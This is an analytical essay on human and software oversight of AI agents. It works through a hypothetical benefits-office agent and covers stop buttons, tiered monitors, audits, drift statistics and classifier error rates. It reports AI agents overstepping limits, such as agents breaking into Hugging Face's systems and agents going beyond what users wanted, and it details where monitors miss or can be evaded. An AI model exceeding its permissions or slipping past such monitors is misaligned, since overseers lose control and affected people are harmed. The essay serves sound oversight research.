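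After three working days, a newspaper reports that the office has wrongly refused 1,200 households. The provider can show that it supplied a working stop button, and the office that it appointed the clerk as overseer and gave them a day's training. The clerk was on duty and never pressed the button, so they look like the one person who failed to act. In Fink's terms, the clerk had authority but lacked comprehension and a suitable environment. Other people could have provided both when they decided, months earlier, what the screen would show and who would get the totals.

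The clerk might still escape blame. Elish gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians couldn't have known, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. But the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. A newspaper that broke the benefits story in the first week would know that the clerk had a stop button but would have no such inquiry to draw on.

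One remedy is to change who is held responsible for such failures. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law review article, proposes shifting liability from people in the loop to people outside it. Green would still hold operators responsible, but would judge them less harshly if their superiors had no evidence that anyone could do the job.

### Proof before adoption

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify a system in two stages before they use it. In the first, the agency explains in writing why an algorithm should play any part in the decision. Green would ban some uses altogether, including facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency may automate most of it. People should decide alone if the decision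 needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. They should also decide alone in mixed cases, unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

The agency must also show that the oversight works. Researchers would first test it on lay people in a laboratory and then on the staff who would do the job. If the tests go well and the agency adopts the system, it must keep monitoring how staff use it.

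In the second stage, the agency publishes its case, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

The benefits office could run such a test by planting wrong refusals in a trial and counting how often the clerk stops the agent. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight is effective. The clerk's arrangement would pass a checklist because it has a button, a named overseer and a training record, but it would almost certainly fail the experiment.

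But a trial covers only the faults someone thinks to plant. The office might test the clerk with forged payslips and never with yearly pay figures.

### How far the argument reaches

Supporters of a legal duty can reply that this argument applies only to nominal oversight. Levitina (2024) takes roughly this position in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, calling human oversight a fundamental safeguard but criticising both laws for neglecting its quality. On this view, the office should give the clerk the daily totals, access to the log and fewer decisions to watch.

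The reply only partly succeeds, because the seven policies on "meaningful" oversight were already an attempt to improve quality, and Green found little evidence that their measures help. But Green leaves open how good human oversight could become and mentions some promising methods, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. That could help caseworkers with the 2,000 referred claims if the agent recommends an outcome, but not with the other 8,000, which the agent decides alone.

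A better reply is that Green studied a different task. The article defines oversight as human judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction or decision, so its evidence bears mainly on overrides. An overseer can interrupt the agent without judging any single claim better than the agent does. It may be enough to see the jump in daily refusals and pause the agent while someone finds out why.

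People can sometimes stop a system without understanding it. Perez notes that when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. But intervening without understanding can also make things worse. Elish recounts that in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that the safety system had started automatically, and part of the reactor core melted. The worry about legitimacy also applies to interruption, since a stop button can reassure the public as easily as a human reviewer can.

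Removing the human reviewer can also do harm. Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit that found 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent when a person reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the figures give little support for removing reviewers or for relying on them alone.

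Green explicitly rejects leaving algorithms to run without human supervisors, but argues that the presence of a supervisor is not a reason to accept a system that would otherwise be unacceptable.

Perez's study of AI incidents suggests that a missing stop is a common problem too. Two language models coded 1,213 cases of harm and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of them. In cases of economic harm where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional, while for agentic systems it was mostly technical. The 80 per cent figure may be too high, because a fault that someone halts early is less likely to enter an incident database. The figure also doesn't show how often an overseer, like the clerk, had a button but no reason to press it.

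## The case for software monitors, with people called in when needed

A clerk checking 8,000 claims a day would have only 3.6 seconds for each, which is too little time, but software can process them all. Many AI companies therefore favour having software monitor everything an agent does and people decide only the risky or uncertain cases. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, whose authors include academics and staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, argues for this approach. An automated monitor follows the agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or refers the case to a person.

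Software monitors are attractive mostly because they save staff time. A monitor with a 1 per cent false alarm rate would raise about 80 false alarms a day at the benefits office. At three minutes each, checking them would take four hours, compared with 400 hours for approving every claim. Staff would also have to deal with the real faults, but the work would still be much closer to one person's job than to fifty people's. Approving everything may not even be safer, since people who confirm hundreds of routine actions tend to stop reading them.

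Agents also act more than they used to. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that "action" tools, which edit files, run code or move money, rose from 27 per cent of the tools agents use in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. In March 2026, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. The benefits agent would decide about 2,000 claims in that time.

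People and software can work well together in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face's security team and its own agents detected and stopped them, Perez notes. Other monitors act without calling anyone. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories, which sent any request involving cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. This is fast, but no person considers whether a particular request was harmless.

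Some critics would rather limit what agents can do than monitor them, for example by running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains their mistakes. Srikumar and Nguyen answer that limits work only against failures that someone predicted. The benefits office needs both limits and monitoring, because cutting the agent off from the payment system would prevent mistaken payments but also block the intended ones.

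### Which actions wait for a person

OpenAI's Operator, a 2025 agent that used a web browser on its user's behalf, combined three controls. It asked for confirmation before consequential steps, such as placing an order or sending an email. On sensitive sites, such as email or banking, a "watch mode" required the user to follow along and paused the agent if the user left. It also refused some tasks, including bank transfers.

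Amazon's Bedrock, a service for building agents, offers two levels of human control. In the simpler one, the user accepts or rejects a proposed action. In the other, which Amazon calls return of control, the agent passes the action and its details to the deployer's application, where a person can change them before the action is carried out. LangChain, a software toolkit, lets developers mark particular tools as needing review. When an agent tries to use one, it saves its progress and waits until a reviewer approves, edits or rejects the action.

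The option to edit is useful because a caseworker who sees a payment of €6,000 that should be €600 can correct the amount and let the claim go through, instead of rejecting it and starting again.

These products also differ in who decides what needs a check. OpenAI chose most of Operator's checkpoints itself, whereas developers using Bedrock and LangChain choose their own. Partnership on AI suggests basing that choice on the stakes of an action, how easily someone can reverse it, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design allows it to do. An agent that picks its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs closer monitoring than one that follows a fixed procedure.

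The size of an action is a poor guide to its risk. Chen, Liu and colleagues point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) that a single click can confirm a destructive operation. A typed command is often easier to audit than a click, but it usually has more direct power over files and networks.

Partnership on AI classes payments, deletions and messages as irreversible. Every claim in the benefits office ends in a letter and many end in a payment, so a rule that a person must approve every irreversible action would bring back the 50 reviewers. The office would have to make finer distinctions, perhaps like these:

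| Step | If the agent gets it wrong | Can the office undo it? | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a claim for a caseworker | The caseworker loses some time | Yes | The agent proceeds and keeps a log |
| Pay a small claim | The office overpays a household | With difficulty, once the household has spent the money | Software checks the amount, and a person reviews unusual ones |
| Refuse a claim | A household cannot pay its rent | Only in part, since the money arrives late | Software checks each refusal and the daily total, and a person reviews anything unusual |
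| Delete a claimant's record | The household may have to apply again | No, unless there is a backup | A person approves every deletion |

Refusals are the hardest to place. They are serious enough to justify human approval, but there are 1,600 on a normal day, and checking each for three minutes would take 80 hours.

### Widening an agent's permissions

Under graduated autonomy, an agent starts with narrow permissions and gains wider ones if its record is good. The benefits agent might begin by making recommendations to caseworkers, who would decide each claim. Later it could approve small claims on its own, and only after that could it deny any. A serious error would return it to the previous stage.

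The lower the error rate the office will accept, the longer the record each step requires. If an agent has an error rate of *p*, the chance that a random sample of *n* decisions contains no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if caseworkers check a random sample of 300 decisions and find no errors, the office can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent.

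At 8,000 decisions a day, an error rate of 1 per cent would still mean 80 wrong decisions daily. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, or eight a day, caseworkers would have to check 3,000 decisions without finding an error. At three minutes each, that would take 150 hours, which is feasible if done only once.

The office may have to repeat the trial, however. The record applies only to one version of the agent under the conditions of the trial, so 3,000 correct decisions based on monthly pay are no evidence of how the agent handles yearly pay. Strictly speaking, the office should also start again whenever the provider replaces the model. If that happens every month, staff will be tempted to carry the old record over to the new version.

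Permissions can also widen without any formal decision. According to Anthropic's study of agent use, experienced users let more actions go through automatically, perhaps because the agents have a good record or just out of habit.

### How many agents document these controls

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. They found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others act autonomously with no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n.

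Some business platforms only let the user stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. On such a platform, the benefits office might not be able to stop the agent that is refusing claims without also stopping the one that books appointments.

Three command-line agents ask for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files, and four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five agents offer a watch mode. By contrast, users of Perplexity's Comet and of Browser Use's agent cannot easily intervene between giving an instruction and receiving the result.

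On business platforms, people often do their work when the agent is being designed. Someone chooses the triggers and permissions, and the agent then starts whenever an email arrives or a database changes. Staufer and colleagues found six platforms where nobody is involved while such an agent carries out a task. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. A business could therefore give an agent much more freedom by changing how it starts, even if the agent has no record of good performance.

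Monitoring is less well documented. Ten agents show a detailed trace of their actions and reasoning, and six show a summary. Twelve have no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach their usage limit.

These figures describe documentation, not how the agents behave, which Staufer and colleagues did not test. They may therefore miss stops that exist and count stops that work badly. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 responses the researchers sought contained substantive comments. The figures are also nearly a year old. Even so, an undocumented stop is not much use in an emergency, and a deployer choosing an agent has to rely on much the same documents.

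### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

AI companies use agents in their own work, including models that they have not released. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system for such agents with four automated layers:

- activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal activity;
- a model-based reviewer, which is an AI model that assesses what the agent did;
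- an investigative agent;
- an automated investigation.

A human response comes after these. The order suggests that checks requiring few resources cover most of the activity, and those requiring more cover only what looks suspicious. In the benefits office, the equivalent of the probes would run on all 8,000 claims, while a person might see a handful.

The evidence includes agents' reasoning and tool use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an earlier version of the system, from March 2026, reviewed sessions after they had ended. Such a review can lead to a fix before the next session, but it comes too late to prevent what the agent has already done. OpenAI said the earlier system had found cases that would probably have gone unnoticed, which led the company to change its safeguards and the model's standing instructions. It also acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how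 much the monitor missed in real use.

Coverage matters as much as accuracy, because a monitor cannot flag a session it never receives. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. It tests its monitoring system against recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal activity, and has people try to defeat the monitors.

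*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes one such outside test. Rein works for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Kaufman for Redwood Research, a safety research group. Over three weeks they had access to OpenAI's code, internal documents and monitor settings, and they interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. They found gaps in what the system covered as of 21 July 2026.

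OpenAI relies more on alignment, which means training a model to behave as intended, than on monitoring. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's abilities and risks, calls alignment the company's "primary lever". Monitors also help OpenAI judge whether that training has worked. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra probably does behave better, although the drop could also mean that its misbehaviour is harder to recognise.

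OpenAI has interrupted a model at least once because of what it observed while the model was in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on one task for a long time. Its persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it learned to write new tests and improve the model's training.

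This is the process supporters of monitoring hope for, and it took place under favourable conditions. OpenAI had built the model, could examine it closely and had few users to disappoint, while the benefits office has none of these advantages.

### What company frameworks promise about a running model

OpenAI's pause was voluntary, since its framework, like those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, deals mainly with delaying or withholding a model. Microsoft's 2022 standard does cover interruption and rollback, and Staufer and colleagues still cited it as the company's framework in their index.

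In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and agreeing on shared checkpoints for new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez objects that such proposals address how fast companies develop new models but not how anyone would stop one already in operation.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers models in use. It describes isolated environments for research, close monitoring of internal use, protection against misuse and misalignment in external use, and procedures for responding to incidents and disclosing them. It is useful to know how the company manages risk, but this description gives a deployer less to rely on than a promise to keep a working way to stop the models.

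Many sellers of agents offer less. Staufer and colleagues found references to a safety framework of some kind for 15 of the 30 agents, and no documentation of one for ten. Business platforms more often advertise certificates for data security. The benefits office may take such a certificate as reassurance that strangers cannot read its files, but it cannot learn from the certificate whether it can halt the agent halfway through a batch of claims.

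### Computing, reviewers and privacy

Monitoring everything thoroughly is expensive. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example of a bank whose agents take on new clients, keeping and processing a record of every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be impractical, and the data is spread across several companies that do not share it. In its June 2026 plan for monitoring its own agents, Google DeepMind expects to need "increasingly costly measures".

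Tiered checks can reduce computing costs. Anthropic's classifiers for detecting breaches of its policies originally added 23 per cent to these costs. The company cut this to about 1 per cent by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the light check flagged.

Invented figures can illustrate the saving. Suppose the light check adds 0.5 per cent to the cost and passes 2 per cent of the activity to the thorough check, which would add 23 per cent if it covered everything. The total added cost is 0.5 + (0.02 × 23), or just under 1 per cent. However, a fault that the light check misses never reaches the thorough one. A cheap first check may also be harder to find for agents, because a harmful sequence of actions can consist of steps that each look normal.

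It is harder to manage with fewer reviewers. Srikumar and Nguyen compare reviewing with cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71 per cent of staff in security operations centres report burnout. Someone reviewing a bank's agent has to judge whether a decision was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as skill in sorting alerts. Cases involving housing law also require specialist knowledge. If each of the benefits office's 80 daily false alarms took 15 minutes to review instead of three, reviewing them would take 20 hours a day.

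A serious incident costs far more to investigate. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and a message board with about 1.2 million file fragments. The investigators spent roughly $400,000 using AI to read this material, a sum few benefits offices could pay, and then had to worry about whether the AI's account of the other agents was accurate.

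Monitoring reduces the privacy of people who may never have chosen to use the system. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models can find unknown faults in an AI system by analysing how users respond to it. This method is attractive because nobody has to know in advance what to look for, but it requires software to read what people wrote, perhaps about their debts or health.

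The benefits agent's log contains each household's income and rent. If the provider runs the monitor, another company handles this information too. The log also shows which decisions each caseworker overrode, so a manager could use it to assess staff. The EU AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but the GDPR requires them to hold no more personal data than they need.

Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format for agents' logs, with rules from the start on what to record, who may read the logs and how long to keep them. The office could replace names with case numbers and let staff open a file only after an alarm. But it would have to keep the pay figures, because without them nobody could discover that the agent was reading annual pay as monthly pay.

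### Models that run beyond the provider's reach

Providers can monitor most commercial models because each request passes through their servers. But developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers without sending anything back. The developer then has no logs to read and can't cut off access. It can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it, and users can retrain the old one to remove its safeguards.

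Open-source agent software does not necessarily prevent a company from monitoring how its model is used. For seven of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index, the software that connects the model to its tools is open source. Google's Gemini CLI is one of them, but its model runs on Google's servers, where Google can still monitor requests.

An open-weight model would let the benefits office keep claimants' data in the building, and no order like the American one of June 2026 could make the developer switch the model off overnight. But the office would have to do the monitoring itself or pay someone to do it. If refusals rose in several offices at once, the developer could not notice unless the offices sent it their figures. The EU AI Act would require the company that supplied the agent to monitor it as a high-risk system. That company might not be the one that trained the model, and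 it too would depend on what the offices reported.

### Who chooses the threshold

The provider or the deployer usually decides how suspicious an action must look before the software halts it or calls a person. A low threshold costs the company money for reviewers and delays, while a high one lets through more faults that harm other people. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, companies currently decide what to monitor based on their engineering budgets, but should decide based on the level of risk.

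Suppose the benefits office sets its alarm at a 30 per cent rise in refusals because a lower setting produced too many false alarms. The misread pay records raise refusals by 25 per cent, so the alarm doesn't sound. As a result, 400 households a day wrongly lose their support, even though the office has followed its own rules.

Companies can reply that nobody else knows their systems well enough to choose the threshold. A threshold set by law would not suit every product and could be out of date by the next model, and publishing it could help an attacker stay just below it. Companies can also argue that they have good reason to be careful, since a company is likely to be among the first to suffer if its agents misbehave.

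This argument is fairly convincing for a laboratory monitoring its own staff's agents. It is weaker for the benefits office, where a missed fault mostly harms claimants. The law could let a company use its expertise to choose its own threshold but still require it to explain the choice to regulators and report how often its alarms were correct.

Some people inside the industry accept a role for government. Partnership on AI's report, which has authors from OpenAI and Microsoft, calls for regulatory guidance on designing and evaluating failure detection. Staufer and colleagues conclude from the gaps in their index that voluntary reporting is not enough and that structured requirements may be necessary.

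Companies can also point to outside tests such as Rein and Kaufman's, which let two independent researchers closely examine the monitors. But that test was a three-week pilot that depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Perez would give supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence needed for a decision to stop a system, whether or not the company agrees.

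## Can monitoring detect an unforeseen change in time?

Monitoring can often detect a large change within a day or two if the organisation already measures what changed. A small change takes weeks to distinguish from chance, and an unmeasured change may stay hidden until someone complains or happens to look. The harm done in the meantime depends on what the organisation measures, how it tests the figures and how many alarms its staff can check.

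### What the office can measure

The benefits office could collect five kinds of data about its agent.

| Data | In the benefits office | When it arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Income, rent and household size, and the tax authority's pay records | At once | New kinds of claim don't necessarily lead to wrong decisions |
| Outputs | Grants, refusals, referrals and amounts | At once | The totals show that decisions have changed, but not whether they are correct |
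| Actions | Database queries, payments and letters | At once | Each step can look normal by itself |
| Outcomes | Whether each decision was right, and whether the household kept its home | Weeks or months later | Someone has to investigate each case |
| Complaints | Appeals, phone calls and letters from lawyers | Days or weeks later | Many people who suffer harm never complain |

Outcomes are the best evidence of whether the agent works, but they are the hardest to obtain. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that the correct answers needed to check a system in use are often late, expensive or unavailable. Most monitoring software therefore relies on inputs, outputs and actions instead.

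Complaints are more likely to reveal underpayments than overpayments, because a household that receives too much money has no reason to appeal. Rao and colleagues add that people may not report a problem if reporting is burdensome or if they don't know they can. An office that relied on complaints would learn of wrong refusals weeks late and would almost never learn of overpayments.

Many organisations do not collect even the data that is easy to get. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations monitored their deployed AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. Among small companies, 9 per cent did.

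### Comparing new claims with old ones

One way to look for drift is to compare current data with data from a period when the system worked well. The population stability index, or PSI, which banks use to check credit-scoring models, does this by sorting cases into bands. If *eᵢ* is the share of earlier cases in band *i*, and *aᵢ* is the share of current cases in that band, then:

PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ* / *eᵢ*)

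The index is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they diverge. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a major one.

The misread pay records show how much depends on the bands. The fault makes 400 claimants a day, or 5 per cent of the total, appear to have far higher incomes than they do. With these invented but plausible figures, the index barely moves:

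| Monthly income as the agent reads it | Normal share | Share during the fault | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €1,000 | 30% | 28% | 0.001 |
| €1,000 to €1,999 | 45% | 43% | 0.001 |
| €2,000 to €2,999 | 20% | 19% | 0.001 |
| €3,000 or more | 5% | 10% | 0.035 |

The total is about 0.04, so software using the rule of thumb would raise no alarm while the agent wrongly refused 400 households a day. A separate band for incomes above €10,000 a month would help. If it normally held 0.1 per cent of claims and now held 5.1 per cent, it alone would add about 0.2 to the index. But few people with such incomes apply for housing support, so the office would probably not have created the band.

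Counting refusals works better for this fault. If each of 8,000 claims has a 20 per cent chance of refusal, the daily total has a standard deviation of about 36, so a jump of 400 is about 11 standard deviations. Real totals vary more, because Monday's claims differ from Friday's, but the jump would still be obvious to anyone who looked at the totals.

Comparisons with the past also miss slow changes if the baseline keeps moving. An office that compares each month with the previous one may never see a difference large enough to investigate, even if the agent's decisions are very different after a year.

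Sometimes the data stay the same while the right answer changes. TRENDS Research & Advisory calls this context drift, as opposed to data drift, which is a change in the inputs. For example, the government might raise the income limit for housing support without anyone updating the agent. The agent would keep refusing the same kinds of household at the same rate, so the PSI and the count of refusals would look normal, but many refusals would now be wrong.

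### Auditing a random sample

An audit could catch the outdated income limit. Caseworkers draw a random sample of the agent's decisions and decide each claim again from the original documents. Nobody has to predict what might go wrong, because a caseworker only has to recognise a wrong decision. But audits need many cases to detect a small change.

Suppose the agent normally gets 2 per cent of its decisions wrong, and the rate rises to 3 per cent. The office wants a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With *p₀* as the old error rate and *p₁* as the new one, the number of audits it needs is:

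*n* = [1.645 × √(*p₀*(1 − *p₀*)) + 0.842 × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*))]² ÷ (*p₁* − *p₀*)²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5 and 80 per cent. The result is about 1,400 audits. The office needs 14 days to do them at 100 a day, which would take five hours daily at three minutes each. The rise causes 80 extra errors a day, so the agent will have made about 1,120 extra errors by then.

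With 400 audits a day, the delay would fall to three and a half days and the extra errors to about 280, but the work would take 20 hours a day. Auditing fewer decisions would lengthen the delay. Srikumar and Nguyen mention that network engineers may log only 1 in 1,000 packets of data. At that rate, the office would audit eight decisions a day and need 175 days to detect the change.

The pay-record fault is much easier to detect because it raises the error rate from 2 to 7 per cent. On a normal day, 100 audits would find five or more errors about one time in 20. During the fault, they would do so more than four times in five, so the office would probably have evidence on the first day. This assumes the auditors look at the claimant's own payslips. If they rely on the tax authority's record, they may make the same mistake as the agent.

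Audits are least useful for faults that affect few people. If the agent mishandles eight claims a day from people under legal guardianship, a random sample of 100 has about a 10 per cent chance of including any of those claims. The office could sample that group more heavily, but only if it already suspected a problem there.

### Why daily tests need different limits

The calculation of 1,400 audits assumes that the office waits for all the results and tests them once. In practice, an overseer would want to check the results every morning, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. An office that raised the alarm whenever it found at least five errors in a day's 100 audits would have about 13 false alarms in a working year of 250 days, and a slightly better than even chance of at least one in any 14 working days. Testing the running total each day is also certain to produce a false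 alarm eventually if the office keeps using the limit meant for a single test.

Sequential methods set limits that allow for repeated looks. A common one is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which keeps a running score:

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + *wₜ*)

Here *Sₜ* is the score after audit number *t*. The weight *wₜ* is ln(*p₁*/*p₀*) if the decision was wrong and ln((1 − *p₁*)/(1 − *p₀*)) if it was right. To detect a rise in the error rate from 2 to 3 per cent, each error adds 0.405 to the score and each correct decision subtracts 0.010. The score tends to fall back to zero while the error rate stays at 2 per cent, but climbs if it reaches 3 per cent. The alarm sounds when the score passes a set limit.

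By a standard approximation, a limit of 4 would give the office roughly one false alarm a year at 100 audits a day. With that limit, CUSUM would detect the rise to 3 per cent after about 14 days on average, and the pay-record fault in two or three days. It lets the overseer check the score every day without a false alarm every month, but the overseer still has to wait for evidence to build up.

The test still depends on someone choosing the size of change to look for. If the error rate rose only from 2 to 2.2 per cent, the score would tend to fall, and the alarm might not sound for months while the agent made 16 extra errors a day.

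### Checking every decision with software

Audits and counts can show that the agent has changed, but they don't identify most of its wrong decisions. A classifier can check every decision, but serious errors are so rare that most of its alarms may be false.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the agent's decisions is seriously wrong, or eight a day. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of them finds about seven. If it has a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, it also flags about 160 of the other 7,992 decisions. Staff then receive about 167 alerts a day, of which about one in 23 is real. Catching every serious error would add less than one real alert a day. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would help staff much more, because it would leave only about eight false alarms a day.

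Some classifiers already come fairly close to that rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews the actions of the company's programming agent, Claude Code, before the agent takes them. It has a fast first stage and a slower second one, like the company's tiered checks for policy breaches. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the two stages together flagged 0.4 per cent.

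The second stage also cleared some actions that it should have blocked. On 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6 per cent with the first stage alone to 17 per cent with both. With so few cases, the true rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

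If the same rates applied to the benefits agent, staff would receive about 39 alerts a day, about seven of them real. The rates might not apply, because refusing a claim is very different from deleting a file. Anthropic's classifier is harder to mislead because it doesn't receive the agent's explanations or most of the data the agent retrieves. A similar classifier in the benefits office would receive a refusal without the pay record behind it, so it could not detect the misread pay. Including the record would help only if the classifier recognised the figure as yearly pay.

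Error rates also depend heavily on the test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands in a controlled study, far more than human testers did. In a separate test with deliberately hostile cases, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic made improvements.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand account, describes a much less favourable stress test. The testers gave the agent deliberately ambiguous instructions for tasks such as cleaning up old files. The whole system missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 20 per cent of the acceptable ones. Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier.

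The stress test used unusually difficult cases, so 81 per cent is not an estimate for ordinary use. But the gap between the results means a deployer can't rely on a supplier's error rate without checking it. The benefits office would have to test a classifier on the benefit claims it receives, including ambiguous ones.

### Predicting harm from a sequence of steps

A classifier that judges one action at a time can miss a harmful combination of actions, such as an agent reading a confidential file, writing a summary and emailing the summary outside the organisation.

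*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tests a monitor that tries to predict such outcomes. At each step, the monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. Fixed rules turn these into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". Dhodapkar and Pishori used 285 recorded runs to estimate the probability of moving from each level to each of the others in one step. If **P** is the table of these probabilities, then **P***ʰ* gives the probabilities after *h* steps. For example, an agent at the "mild" level had a 13 per cent chance of a violation at the next step and a 46 per cent chance within five steps. The monitor uses separate tables for different types of task and intervenes when the predicted risk passes a limit.

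The recorded runs came from 40 simulated office and technical tasks that an AI model attempted several times each. On 72 runs that the researchers had set aside for testing, the monitor compared well with two versions of an AI judge:

| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms on safe runs | 
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| AI judge that sees one step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| AI judge that also sees recent steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |

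SafetyDrift gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning, which could be enough to pause an agent before it sends an email. It is also very fast because it mostly looks up numbers in a table.

The monitor's accuracy may come mostly from identifying the type of task. All 100 runs of research and communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only six of the 157 technical runs did. A rule that flagged every run except the technical ones would have done about as well as the monitor, catching 97 per cent of the violations with false alarms on 12 per cent of the safe runs.

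Dhodapkar and Pishori also acknowledge that their system cannot read the content of an email, so it may count a message as a leak even if the agent had removed the sensitive parts. Because the same kind of rules labelled the violations and supplied the monitor's input, the test partly measures whether the monitor can predict its own labels.

More than half of the test runs contained a violation, but serious errors in the benefits office are rare. With a false alarm rate of 11.8 per cent, the office would get more than 940 false alarms a day and seven or eight real ones. The monitor would also miss the misread pay records, because the agent takes the same steps in the same order as on any other day.

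### What hospitals have found

Hospitals' experience monitoring narrower AI systems in real use suggests that simple counts are valuable. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 algorithms that process medical images more than 10,000 times a week. For two of them, the weekly number of runs fell to zero. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. In the other, a change to technical infrastructure had the same effect. Before the team expanded its monitoring in 2024, it often learned of such problems from radiologists who were waiting for results.

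Another fault took much longer to explain. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing on some scans, and each failure looked different. The team found the pattern only at its annual review, when it compared many cases at once. The algorithm could not handle the large images and thin slices that a new type of scanner often produced. The monthly failure rate had risen through much of 2024, but the running average had stayed at a reassuring level, below 5 per cent. When the algorithm failed, specialists had to outline the arteries themselves, and the median turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes.

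In these cases the algorithm produced no result, which is easier to notice than a plausible but wrong result. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, looked for subtler changes in two commercial tools that read chest X-rays. They ran the tools on 1,462 past X-rays from two National Health Service trusts in Britain.

The researchers used a version of CUSUM that allows for differences between patients. A statistical model estimated the probability *pᵢ* that the AI would report a particular finding, given the patient's age and sex. To detect a doubling of the odds, the test adds ln(2/(1 + *pᵢ*)) to the score if the AI reports the finding and subtracts ln(1 + *pᵢ*) if it does not. A finding that is unlikely for that patient therefore raises the score more than an expected one. The researchers simulated 5,000 runs in which nothing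 had changed and set the alarm limits so that about 5 per cent of these runs produced a false alarm.

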